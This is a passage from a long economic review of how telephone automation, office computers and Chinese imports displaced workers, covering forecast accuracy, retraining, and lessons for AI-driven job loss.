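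Feigenbaum and Gross focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired as operators. The number of these women working as operators fell immediately, by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, and did not recover. That range comes from a regression in logarithms, so it may be somewhat too high. By another measure, the switch removed operator jobs equal to 1.5 percent of all the jobs these women held. On average across the sample, 2.9 percent of them had been operators.

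The national figures look quite different. The last column here is calculated from the census totals and age shares that Feigenbaum and Gross report.

| Year | Bell telephones on dial | Operators in the telephone industry | White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | just starting | 134,600 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 152,700 | 42,000 |

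In the first decade of automation, the number of operators grew by more than a third, because the telephone network was growing faster than AT&T could convert it. AT&T's *Evolution of the Switchboard* (1965), a company presentation, estimates that serving the telephones of 1965 with the staffing of 1919 would have taken about a million operators. That overstates the jobs lost, since without automation calls would have cost more and people would have made fewer of them. But it explains how machines could replace operators in hundreds of cities while the national total rose.

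In the 1930s the total number of operators fell by only 16 percent, while the number of young women fell by about 60 percent. The number of other operators, mostly older women, rose. Dial equipment handled local calls, and the remaining long-distance and information work went to experienced staff. The Depression probably contributed by making women less willing to give up a job. A forecaster watching only total employment would have seen a modest decline and missed that the occupation had nearly closed to newcomers.

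### The women who came after

If operator jobs disappeared overnight, the obvious fear was for the young women who would otherwise have taken them. Operator turnover was up to 40 percent a year, according to internal AT&T memos, which meant that far more women held the job at some point than at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

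They found no fall in employment among the next cohorts. After a city switched, the share of young women with a job, which averaged about 40 percent, changed by 0.03 percentage points (standard error 0.43). The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points on the same scale. The best estimate is therefore that other work replaced all of them, but this estimate is only 1.6 standard errors from the result expected if none had been replaced, so the data can't firmly rule that out.

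The occupational figures make the favorable reading more convincing. Among working young women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share employed as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Women aged 21 to 25 moved about equally into secretarial and restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations did not measurably fall. Those aged 16 to 20 went mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

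Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for women the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor's office hired a stenographer. They found little evidence for other explanations. Dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so it can't have made the rest of the economy much more productive. Wages did not visibly fall, but that test covered only 72 cities and could have missed a change of 10 percent in either direction.

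Employment of young women did fall after the switch in the cities that the Depression hit hardest. Manufacturing cities, where most of the new jobs were for men, also did worse. Adjustment through new entrants to the workforce seems to depend on other employers hiring. The same kind of adjustment recurs with office computers and perhaps in the hiring of young workers since 2022.

### The women already at the switchboard

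To follow incumbent operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace women who changed their names at marriage, which census researchers usually can't do. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. This let them follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighborhood, then compared cities that had switched with cities that had not. The table gives their results in percentage points.

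| Age at the first census | Lead over matched women in being a telephone operator ten years later, without a switch | Effect of the switch on still being an operator | Effect of the switch on having any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 16.7 | −5.0 | −2.8 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 21–25 | 25.3 | −8.3 | −3.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 26 and over | 40.5 | −12.0 | −7.5 |
| All | 24.0 | −8.1 | −3.6 |

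The effects on younger operators are small partly because most of them would have left the job anyway. More than half of the operators over 25 who were displaced from the occupation were not working ten years later. Few displaced operators of any age found another job in the telephone industry or ran a switchboard for a different employer.

Operators who kept working also did worse. In cities without dial, former and current operators held occupations that paid about 8 percent more than those of the matched women. Switching to dial removed roughly two thirds of that lead. It also made operators about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures use the typical earnings of each occupation, not each woman's own pay, so they miss pay cuts among women who found similar work. They also miss any unemployment between censuses.

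Turnover may explain why notice didn't protect everyone. If 40 percent of operators leave each year and the company stops hiring permanent staff three years before the switch, only 22 percent remain when it happens, close to the share the engineers expected to need. AT&T did use temporary operators to cover the gap. But the operators who left were mostly young, so a woman of 35 who had made the job her career was more likely to still be there at the switch than the average turnover rate implies.

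In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor published a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, some at exchanges in other cities, and 33 had found work in other industries, many after a period of unemployment and at lower pay. In linked census records, older operators were also more likely than their peers to have moved away. Operators could move to another switchboard because most American towns would not get dial service for years.

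## Office computers and the official projections of occupational growth

The telephone company replaced its operators one exchange at a time, so historians can date each change to a particular night. Office computers spread over about four decades, first as room-sized machines that ran payrolls and accounts and later as desktop machines. Typing and filing jobs declined gradually, with no single date to test a forecast against. People were forecasting the effect of computers on office jobs by the 1960s, and the US government has published outlooks for individual occupations since the 1940s.

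### Two early forecasts

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964, after a decade in which unemployment had been higher at the peak of each boom than at the previous peak. Some people feared that machines would eventually do nearly all work. The commission, whose members included union leaders, company executives and the economist Robert Solow, responded to this fear in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

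They had no direct measure of technological change, so they used output per hour of work. It had grown about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the acceleration came from farms, without which the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

The Commission also looked at how long inventions take to affect the economy. Frank Lynn traced 20 innovations for it and found that the time between a discovery and the recognition of its commercial value had fallen from about 30 years before the First World War to 9 after the Second. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 industrial innovations and found that it took 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow the first. The Commission concluded that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another 5 to have a large effect. It reasoned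 that anything that could transform the economy by the mid-1970s was already in commercial development, so it forecast no sharp break in the next decade.

That forecast proved correct. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) note in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the wave of automation people feared in 1964 did not come. Productivity growth, which the Commission thought might rise further, slowed sharply after 1973. But the Commission's reasoning also limited how far ahead it could forecast. Nobody in 1966 could have identified the desktop computers that reached most offices in the 1980s and 1990s, because Intel did not sell the first commercial microprocessor until 1971.

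The Commission also distinguished how much unemployment there is from who becomes unemployed. For unemployment to hold steady, output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, less any fall in working hours. Output grew too slowly for that in the late 1950s. It grew faster after 1960, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 while technological change continued. Machines did affect which workers lost their jobs, and some places lost many jobs. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954.

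Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin published a much bolder forecast in 1986, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*. Leontief had won a Nobel prize for input-output analysis, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other. Let x be the list of industries' outputs, y the goods final customers buy, and A the table of how much of each product an industry uses per dollar of its own output. Then x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹y. Multiplying each industry's output by the number of clerks, welders or managers it needs per dollar gives the workforce required to produce y.

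Leontief and Duchin changed the entries in these tables to represent the spread of computers, robots and electronic office equipment, then calculated the workforce for 1990 and 2000. In their faster scenario, the economy of 2000 needed over 20 million (11.7 percent) fewer workers than it would have needed to make the same goods with 1980 machines. The clerical share of the workforce fell from 17.8 percent in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000.

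The 20 million figure can't be checked, because no economy was still using 1980's machines in 2000. It was not a forecast of unemployment, which was about 4 percent in 2000. The projected clerical share of employment can be checked against the government's household survey, where the share was about 14 percent in 2000, or about 16 percent if cashiers count as clerical workers, as they did in 1978. Leontief and Duchin correctly projected a fall, but it was between a quarter and two thirds of the size they expected. Their equations could not have shown that the fall would be smaller, because the speed of adoption was an assumption.

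### How the Bureau projects an occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics works from the top down. It multiplies the Census Bureau's population forecasts by its own estimates of the share of each age and sex group that will work or look for work, which gives the size of the labor force. From that and a forecast of the whole economy, BLS staff derive output and employment in each industry. They assume full employment in the final year. Finally they work out how each industry's jobs will divide among occupations, so that

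employment in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry employment × occupation's share of the industry's jobs).

Suppose an insurance industry has a million workers, 100,000 of them clerks. If the Bureau expects the industry to grow by 20 percent and computers to cut the clerks' share from 10 to 8 percent, it projects 96,000 clerks, a decline of 4 percent. If it leaves the share at 10 percent, it projects 120,000. Most of a new technology's effect on an occupation therefore enters the projection through this share, which analysts have to adjust by judgment. In *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the public radio podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, the economist Sarah Matzen said that analysts start with broad trends such as aging, then consider each industry's past trends, then adjust for new forces such as AI.

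The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (2026) cautions that the Bureau does not design its projections to predict rapid changes such as the sudden emergence of a new technology.

### How accurate the projections have been

The Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, compares the 2014 projections with employment in 2024. The Bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time. Simply predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time, because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. The Bureau projected average growth of 6.5 percent, but the actual figure was 12.9 percent, a gap it attributes to the recoveries from the 2008 recession and the pandemic.

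A better test compares the projections with a simple rule that anyone could have applied at the time. The table shows the percentage of jobs that would have to change category for each forecast to match what happened, so lower is better. The figures for 1988 to 2000 come from *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005), and those for 2014 to 2024 are half the summed errors the Bureau reports.

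| Forecast | Official projection | Rule: every share stays the same | Rule: shares keep changing as they did in the previous 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 industries, 1988–2000 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| 9 major occupational groups, 1988–2000 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 338 occupations, 1988–2000 | 7.6 | 8.4 | not available |
| 22 major occupational groups, 2014–24 | 4.8 | 5.8 | not available |
| Detailed occupations, 2014–24 | 9.8 | 10.6 | not available |

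The Bureau's projections for major occupational groups were more accurate than both rules by a good margin. For detailed occupations, the kind a student or displaced clerk would look up, the Bureau's error was only 7 to 9 percent smaller than the error from assuming no change. Stekler and Thomas could not test trend extrapolation for detailed occupations because the definitions had changed. The projections and the extrapolated trends ranked industries by growth equally well, each with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and outcome.

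The Bureau's forecasts for single occupations were often badly wrong. In *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), it checked its projections for 338 occupations, each of which it had placed in one of six categories from "much faster than average" to "decline". It had chosen the right category for 87 and was one category off for another 100. Another 12 were occupations that it had expected to grow much faster than average but that declined, or the reverse. Only 6 of the 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did.

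Maxim Massenkoff, an economist now at Anthropic, examined occupational outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* According to The Indicator from Planet Money, the third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57 percent over the following two decades, while the third with the worst grew by 12 percent. The predicted direction was right roughly 70 percent of the time. The misses included a benign outlook for telegraph operators in the 1940s.

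Accounts of the study differ on how much the projections add to a simple trend. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, write that the projections have "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends", while the podcast's presenters took the study to show that they do better than extrapolation. Both can be true if the gain is real but small, which is roughly what Stekler and Thomas found for industries. Even the occupations with the worst prospects grew by 12 percent on average, or about 0.6 percent a year, so a poor outlook in the Handbook has usually meant slow growth rather than disappearance.

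The Bureau's forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated automation. Andrew Alpert and Jill Auyer of the Bureau traced some of the errors in the 1988 to 2000 projections to expected automation that did not happen in many occupations, which then grew more than projected. For 2014 to 2024, the forecasters expected too little automation. The share of total employment in office and administrative support fell by 2.07 percentage points, and the Bureau had projected less than a third of that fall, an error of 1.44 points. Always assuming more automation, or always assuming less, would have made one of the two sets of projections worse.

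### Swedish workers whose occupations shrank

Even an inaccurate forecast is useful as a record of what informed people believed at the time. If two occupations had the same outlook in 1986 and one then collapsed, the collapse probably surprised workers in that occupation. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to study workers' careers.

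They compared the Bureau's 1986 Handbook with the 2018 edition and classed an occupation as declining if its American employment had fallen by at least a quarter. They then matched these occupations to Swedish records, which cover the whole population, and followed people who were working in 1985 and young enough to still be of working age in 2013. The American classification fit Sweden reasonably well, since employment there in the declining occupations ended up 18 to 33 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in other occupations.

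People in declining occupations may have differed from other workers to begin with. Edin and colleagues therefore compared workers of the same sex, age, education, income and location in 1985, and checked that those in declining occupations also had similar cognitive skills, parents and pre-1985 earnings. In the 2019 version, they also controlled for the Handbook's own forecast, which leaves only the decline that the Bureau had not predicted. Their example is the typist, an occupation that nearly vanished while the number of secretaries grew.

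Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total from 1986 to 2013 than similar people, a loss of roughly 1.4 years' pay over 28 years. The gap was about 2 percent when they were compared with similar people in similar occupations and industries. The 2 percent figure may understate the harm if the same machines also hurt workers in those similar occupations. Some of the earnings gap came from lost work, as total years of employment were 1 to 2 percent lower. Unemployment accounted for about a third of that lost employment, and retraining for just under a tenth.

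Most workers avoided large losses by changing occupations. When employment in an occupation grew 10 percent less than elsewhere, people who worked in it in 1985 were 7 to 9.5 percent less likely to be in it in 2013, but their total earnings fell by only about 1 percent. But those who started in the bottom third of their occupation's pay lost 8 to 11 percent, or two to three years' pay.

In the Swedish data, the worst-paid workers in declining occupations lose most. Edin and colleagues set out a model in which everyone has some skill as a typist and some as a cashier and picks the better-paid job. If typing pay falls and changing jobs is free, the model predicts the opposite: the best typists lose most, because few of them are equally good cashiers, while poor typists were never earning much more than they could as cashiers. The model fits the data only if changing occupation is costly and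 costs most for people who would be weak in the new one, for example because they take longer to find a job.

These losses are relative to other workers. The median Swedish wage was growing by about 1.8 percent a year, so absolute losses were probably smaller. Sweden also had strong unions and generous retraining. Edin and colleagues found similar or smaller losses in American survey data, but those estimates are much less precise. Studies of American mass layoffs typically find losses of 7 to 14 percent of earnings or more, which suggests that a shrinking occupation does less damage than a closing plant. Workers in a shrinking occupation can often change jobs without a spell out of work. The Swedish sample contains only people already working in 1985, so it can't show what happened to young people who would otherwise have become typists.

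### Moving toward the new jobs

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, studied how workers enter growing occupations, which is a separate question from how they leave declining ones. They compared the growth of occupations in industries that spent heavily on computers and communications after 1980 with the growth of manufacturing occupations after 1900, when factories were adopting electricity and assembly lines. They estimated how much faster an occupation grew if more of its workers were in the industries that benefited.

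After 1900, employment in manufacturing-intensive occupations rose quickly while manufacturing's pay advantage hardly changed. After 1980, relative pay in computer-intensive occupations, such as scientists, instructors and managers, rose in the first decade, but their relative employment did not rise until after 2000, and over forty years it rose about half as much as it had in manufacturing-intensive occupations. Adão and colleagues take this as evidence that workers were slow to move into these occupations. If the cause had been a gradual rise in firms' demand, pay would have risen gradually too.

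In the early period, men over 30 moved into the growing occupations almost as readily as younger men, but in the computer period they did not. The response of younger men was 21 percent larger than that of older men in the early period and 124 percent larger in the computer period, when the estimate for older men was indistinguishable from zero.

The explanation Adão and colleagues offer is that a farm worker in 1900 already did work much like a factory hand's, whereas a clerk in 1980 did not do work much like a scientist's. They measured this with a distance between occupations. Let x be the share of an occupation's work that is manual, routine or cognitive. The distance from occupation o to occupation o′ is

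D = Σ xₒ ln(xₒ/xₒ′), summed over the three kinds of task.

In an invented example, a factory hand's work is 50 percent manual, 40 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive, and a farm worker's is 60, 30 and 10 percent. The distance between the two occupations is 0.02. The distance between a scientist, at 20, 20 and 60 percent, and a clerk, at 10, 70 and 20 percent, is 0.55. In the data, the occupations that gained from computers were significantly further from the rest of the economy than those that gained from factory electrification. Among computer-intensive occupations, the more distant ones had weaker employment growth and stronger pay growth, as one would expect if few people could do the work.

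When older workers can't move into the new work, its higher pay persists and gives young people a reason to train for it, so employment there grows only as fast as young cohorts replace old ones. Adão and colleagues reproduce the computer period in a model by assuming that older workers don't respond to pay. If they respond strongly, the same model produces a transition similar to that of the early twentieth century.

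The sample includes only men, although most typists and secretaries, the workers most relevant here, were women. It also records entry into computer-intensive occupations, not where displaced clerks went, so it doesn't conflict with the Swedish finding that most people coped. A typist could move to reception or sales without becoming a systems analyst. Adão and colleagues had no comparable data on tasks for 1900, so they assumed that occupations ranked much as they did in 1980. Older workers might also have stayed in their occupations for reasons unrelated to skill, though many of the usual obstacles to changing, such as having to move from the countryside to a city, were greater in 1900.

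### Routine jobs and recessions

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, first circulated in 2012, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu showed that American employment in routine occupations, both clerical and factory work, fell after the mid-1980s almost entirely in and around three recessions. These recessions, in 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, together lasted 34 months. The routine jobs did not return in the recoveries, which is largely why total employment recovered slowly each time.

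A plausible reason for the pattern is that reorganizing an office temporarily reduces output, and that output is worth least when customers are scarce. A manager who has known for years that software could do the filing may act only when sales fall. If so, forecasters can learn little from an expansion about how many jobs are already at risk, and projections that assume full employment in the final year will miss the timing of job losses. Goldman Sachs has since used the same timing in its forecasts for AI.

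But a steady loss can also produce steps. Suppose technology removes 0.5 percent of an occupation's jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1 percent in each of six good years and takes away 6 percent in the one bad year. Employment then grows 0.5 percent a year for six years and falls 6.5 percent in the seventh. All the net job loss happens in the recession, even though technology removes jobs at the same rate throughout. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan found evidence for this reading in 2015, when they showed that middle-skill occupations have long been more cyclical than others, partly because so many middle-skill workers are in construction and manufacturing.

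Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested whether other rich countries also had the slow job recoveries that followed recent American recessions. Those countries bought computers and lost middle-skill jobs too, so they should have had slow recoveries if technology was the cause. Across 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, employment did not recover more slowly after the recent ones, and industries with more routine work did no worse than the rest. The slow American recoveries may therefore be partly due to American employers or institutions.

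Job advertisements provide better support for the recession account. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers in the American cities hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and still had these higher requirements at the end of 2015. Firms that raised their requirements also invested more in equipment. This is evidence that the recession changed how firms organize work, but it doesn't show how many routine jobs would have disappeared a few years later anyway. Either way, the timing mattered for workers. In Sweden, earnings losses in declining occupations were worst in the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008.

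## Chinese imports: how workers adjusted to a fast shock

American furniture, clothing and electronics workers had less than ten years to find other work, whereas the Swedes whose occupations shrank after 1985 had decades. Goods from China rose from 2.0 percent of American spending on manufactured goods in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007, when the share levelled off (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Places versus people*). Factory workers lose their jobs whether a machine or a plant in China takes over the work, and economists have followed the American workers for nearly twenty years, which they have rarely managed to do for workers replaced by machines.

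Past trends would have been a poor guide to how fast China's share would grow from its 1991 level of 0.7 percent. A forecaster in 2000 who extended the rise since 1991 in a straight line would have expected about 3 percent in 2007, and one who assumed steady percentage growth would have expected 4.5 percent. Neither method accounts for China joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, after a decade of market reforms.

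Economists' bigger mistake was about how workers would adjust. They noticed China's export boom fairly early, but most expected modest harm because they assumed that workers would move between industries and regions until the loss was spread thinly. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) illustrates this view with Hickory, North Carolina, a center of furniture making. If a factory there closed, economists expected its workers to end up little worse off than people with similar skills in service jobs in Houston or Miami. But studies from 1993 and 2000 had already found that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn less permanently, and that less-educated workers rarely left places in decline.

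### Comparing one place with another

Autor, Dorn and Hanson divide the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where most residents both live and work. Each zone's exposure to Chinese imports is

the sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × growth in Chinese imports, as a share of American spending on that industry's goods).

If a tenth of a zone's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by 30 percent of American furniture spending, that adds 3 percentage points to the zone's exposure. If the same tenth packed meat, and Chinese meat imports hardly grew, it would add almost nothing. A regression then relates the change in each zone's employment to its exposure. It controls for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so it in effect compares zones that had the same share of factory workers but made different things.

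Imports also rise when Americans buy more overall, which helps local factories and would hide some of the damage. To isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China, the three economists used Chinese sales of the same goods in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict US imports in each industry. This works if those sales grew because Chinese factories improved, but not if demand for the goods shifted in all the rich countries at once.

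### Places recovered their jobs but not their employment rates

The 2025 study uses payroll records from 43 states. The table gives its estimates for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, relative to the average zone. The 2010 total is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
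| Other jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | just over −1 |

The manufacturing loss was about one factory job in seven by 2019, and it had kept growing for years after imports levelled off. Employment in other sectors also grew, but mostly after 2010, and more than half of the gains were in health care and education. By 2019 the number of local jobs had recovered, but the share of adults in work was still lower because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs.

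Autor and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about employment rates in 2021, using different data. They found that 86 percent of the manufacturing loss showed up as a fall in the overall employment rate. Income per person between 2000 and 2019 grew about 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government payments made up little of the difference. Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive only after they retire or qualify as too disabled to work. Spending on programs for poor households hardly changed.

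Employment held up better in places with more graduates. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults in Hickory had a manufacturing job and 16 percent had a degree, while in Raleigh the figures were 17 and 34 percent. In zones with a below-median share of graduates, each percentage point of exposure cut the manufacturing employment rate by 1.7 points and the total rate by 2.5, so other local employers cut jobs too. Zones with more graduates also lost factory jobs, but their overall employment rate eventually rose, partly because people left. Each point of exposure reduced the working-age population of these zones by about 9 percent by 2019.

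Speed alone doesn't explain the damage. Japan's exports of cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985, and a study that Autor and colleagues cite found no effect on local employment rates in the United States. Autor and colleagues also note that the surge in exports from Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan in that period hit relatively rich and well-educated places. The factories that competed with China were mostly in smaller towns in the Southeast and Midwest, where manufacturing had moved in the mid-twentieth century.

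### People

The new jobs mostly went to people other than the workers who lost out. Autor and colleagues followed everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports had lowered their employment rate by about one percentage point. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but this may overstate the recovery because the calculation drops people when they turn 65. Nobody older than 45 in 2000 is still in it by 2019, and older workers were probably the most likely to have left work for good.

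By 2019 these workers were also 1.2 points less likely to have a manufacturing job in the same zone and 2.5 points more likely to have another kind of job there. They were 1.6 points less likely to be working in a different zone, the reverse of what the standard models assume.

People may have stayed because they had family nearby, because housing got cheaper as the town declined, and because the places they might have moved to were often losing factories too. Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak proposed the last explanation in 2022. Autor and colleagues found that fewer workers moved into exposed zones from elsewhere, which is consistent with that explanation, though they could not tell where the workers who stayed away would have come from.

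Factory workers who had been in the bottom or middle third of national earnings became less likely to reach the top third, and those in the middle became more likely to fall to the bottom third. High earners had almost caught up by 2019. The lowest-paid workers in the declining Swedish occupations also did badly.

Most of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never took factory jobs. They were largely white, American-born men without degrees. Only 14 percent of the fall came from factory workers moving into other local jobs. The new service jobs went mainly to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American job, and more of these workers were women and graduates. All the net job growth was in industries that pay comparable workers less than the average industry does. When American cities automated their telephone exchanges, the next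 cohort of young women also found other work, but there the older operators could move to a switchboard in another town.

The evidence on who moved into exposed zones is weaker than the rest. In 2021, Autor and colleagues found slightly fewer working-age people in exposed zones, with clear falls among the foreign-born and among Americans aged 25 to 39. In 2025, they found that exposure raised the working-age population by 3 to 5 percent. The 2021 regressions control for each zone's initial share of immigrants and graduates, while the main 2025 regressions control only for region and the manufacturing share, so the 2025 estimate may include immigrants who were moving to these places for reasons unrelated to China. But they found that the growth began only around 2009, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain it. Both studies found that exposed zones lost factory jobs and had lower employment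 rates.

### The dispute over size and method

Some of the dispute is over the exposure measure, which multiplies each industry's share of local jobs by national growth in that industry's imports. Zones with a lot of furniture making might have declined for reasons other than imports, so local shares alone are weak evidence of causation. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel showed in 2022 that the method can still work if the surges in imports were unrelated to whatever else was affecting each industry. They recommended testing whether exposure is correlated with job changes from before the imports arrived, which the imports could not have caused. Autor and colleagues report no such correlation in the large majority of tests. They also adopted the control for manufacturing's share of jobs, without which the method would partly compare factory towns with everywhere else.

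China's contribution to the national decline in manufacturing is much less certain. Multiplying the local effect by average exposure gives a fall of 1.54 percentage points in manufacturing's share of the working-age population between about 2000 and 2019, or 55 percent of the actual fall. That calculation assumes that a zone with no exposure would have been unaffected. But cheap imports also left consumers everywhere with more money to spend, and a comparison between zones can't detect effects that all of them shared. *you autor know*, a critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that readers have widely mistaken these relative effects for the overall impact. Bertrand (2021), in a comment on the paper, questioned the shock's importance for the national decline but not the finding that it had left some communities battered. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing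 workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the loss of manufacturing jobs to China. The two figures use different measures, but they differ enough that neither should be quoted as settled.

Economic models generally find that trade with China brought a small gain for the United States as a whole, and Autor and colleagues do not claim that the country lost overall. But they calculate that average real income fell in a substantial number of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of the savings from cheaper goods.

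The other dispute is about service jobs. *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2019) used confidential Census records of individual workplaces. It found that in well-educated areas, most of the lost manufacturing jobs were at sites that stayed open and switched to research, design, management or wholesale. In less-educated areas, plants closed and few service jobs replaced the lost ones. A later version, *The China Shock Revisited* (2024), attributes about 40 percent of the manufacturing job loss to such switching and finds that most of the shift to services happened inside firms that added service jobs while cutting factory jobs.

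Autor and colleagues replied in 2021 that they could not find extra service employment in exposed zones on average, though they confirmed the contrast between more and less educated areas. In 2025, using payroll records for the same two decades, they too found large gains in service jobs, most of them after 2010. They still object that the gains went to other people, since a factory that converts to services can replace its machinists with newly hired managers. If converted factories had mostly kept their staff, the payroll records should show many manufacturing workers moving into services, but they show few.

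### Retraining

The U.S. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to give people who lost jobs to imports longer unemployment benefits and free training. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how rarely the program worked as intended. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981, but the Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81 percent to less than 15 percent. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Certifications after 1980 peaked at about 280,000 workers in 2010, three years after the surge in Chinese imports had ended. The program lapsed in 2022.

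Schochet and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica published the best-known evaluation in 2012. It compared people in the program with similar people who claimed only ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that the program had little effect on whether participants were working or studying. The conservative Heritage Foundation cited it and three earlier evaluations in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to let the program expire.

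However, the workers in the study had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and training could last two or three years. Many of them therefore finished training and began looking for work during the worst recession in decades, while people in the comparison group may have found jobs before it started. The study followed them for only four years, and the two groups could also have differed in ways the researchers had no data on.

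*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) gets around that last problem by using differences among the government investigators who decided whether imports had caused each layoff. Some investigators approved more applications than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different odds of getting help for reasons unrelated to their skills. Hyman linked the applications to Census earnings records for about 300,000 workers.

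Workers who got the training gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they took it. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers without it. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But the yearly advantage shrank, and by the tenth year the two groups earned the same. Hyman thinks the new skills became obsolete. Most trainees took short vocational courses, and the advantage faded only in states where training was brief.

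The program cost about $50,000 per worker over two years, roughly $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for extended benefits. The gain in earnings was about the same. Hyman estimates a rate of return between 0 and 9 percent and considers it a lower bound, partly because training may have kept some people off disability insurance, which trade-displaced workers claimed more often than they used this program. The return to society as a whole would also be higher, because the extended benefits transfer money to workers rather than use up resources.

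In counties with high unemployment, training also raised the chance of moving to another commuting zone by about 20 percentage points and of changing industry by about 28. Losing a factory job did not have that effect on its own.

### What may carry over to AI

Manufacturing employment in the 43 states fell about 29 percent, from 17 million in 2000 to 12 million in 2019. As in farming, retirement could have absorbed a national decline of that size with few layoffs, although the losses were fastest in the first decade. Instead, many workers were laid off because whole plants closed in towns where many people worked in plants. AI could cause similar layoffs if it removes jobs faster than people retire, or removes them a whole workplace at a time.

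Office work is more geographically dispersed than factory work, and Leibenluft expects that job losses from AI may be less concentrated too. If so, the knock-on losses at local shops and suppliers should be smaller, except in towns that depend on a large call center. An insurer that needs fewer customer service representatives can also move some to other jobs, which a closed furniture factory can't do.

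Two other differences could make adjusting to AI harder. Places with many graduates coped with Chinese imports partly because growing industries hired graduates, but AI may reduce demand for some of the work graduates do. Chinese imports also stopped gaining market share after about 2010, so workers who retrained then were adjusting to a stable level of competition, whereas AI is still improving quickly. If the skills workers learned in short courses after the China shock lost their value within ten years, skills learned now could lose theirs sooner.

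Hyman's results suggest that many people who retrain would need to retrain again, which weakens Levy Yeyati's case for investing in retraining. Levy Yeyati's model treats the China shock as a precedent. In the model, displaced workers who wait too long for a retraining place give up on work permanently, so adding places makes faster automation safer. But the model assumes that people who retrain stay in their new line of work.

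A program for workers displaced by AI would also need a way to decide who qualifies. Even with customs records of how much furniture arrived from China, investigators struggled to decide which layoffs the imports had caused. No comparable record exists for AI, and executives' explanations of their cuts are a poor substitute. Leibenluft recommends avoiding complicated approvals so that help arrives soon after the layoff. The simplest way to avoid them is to offer the same help to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause.

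## Jobs listed as offshorable or computerizable, and what happened to them

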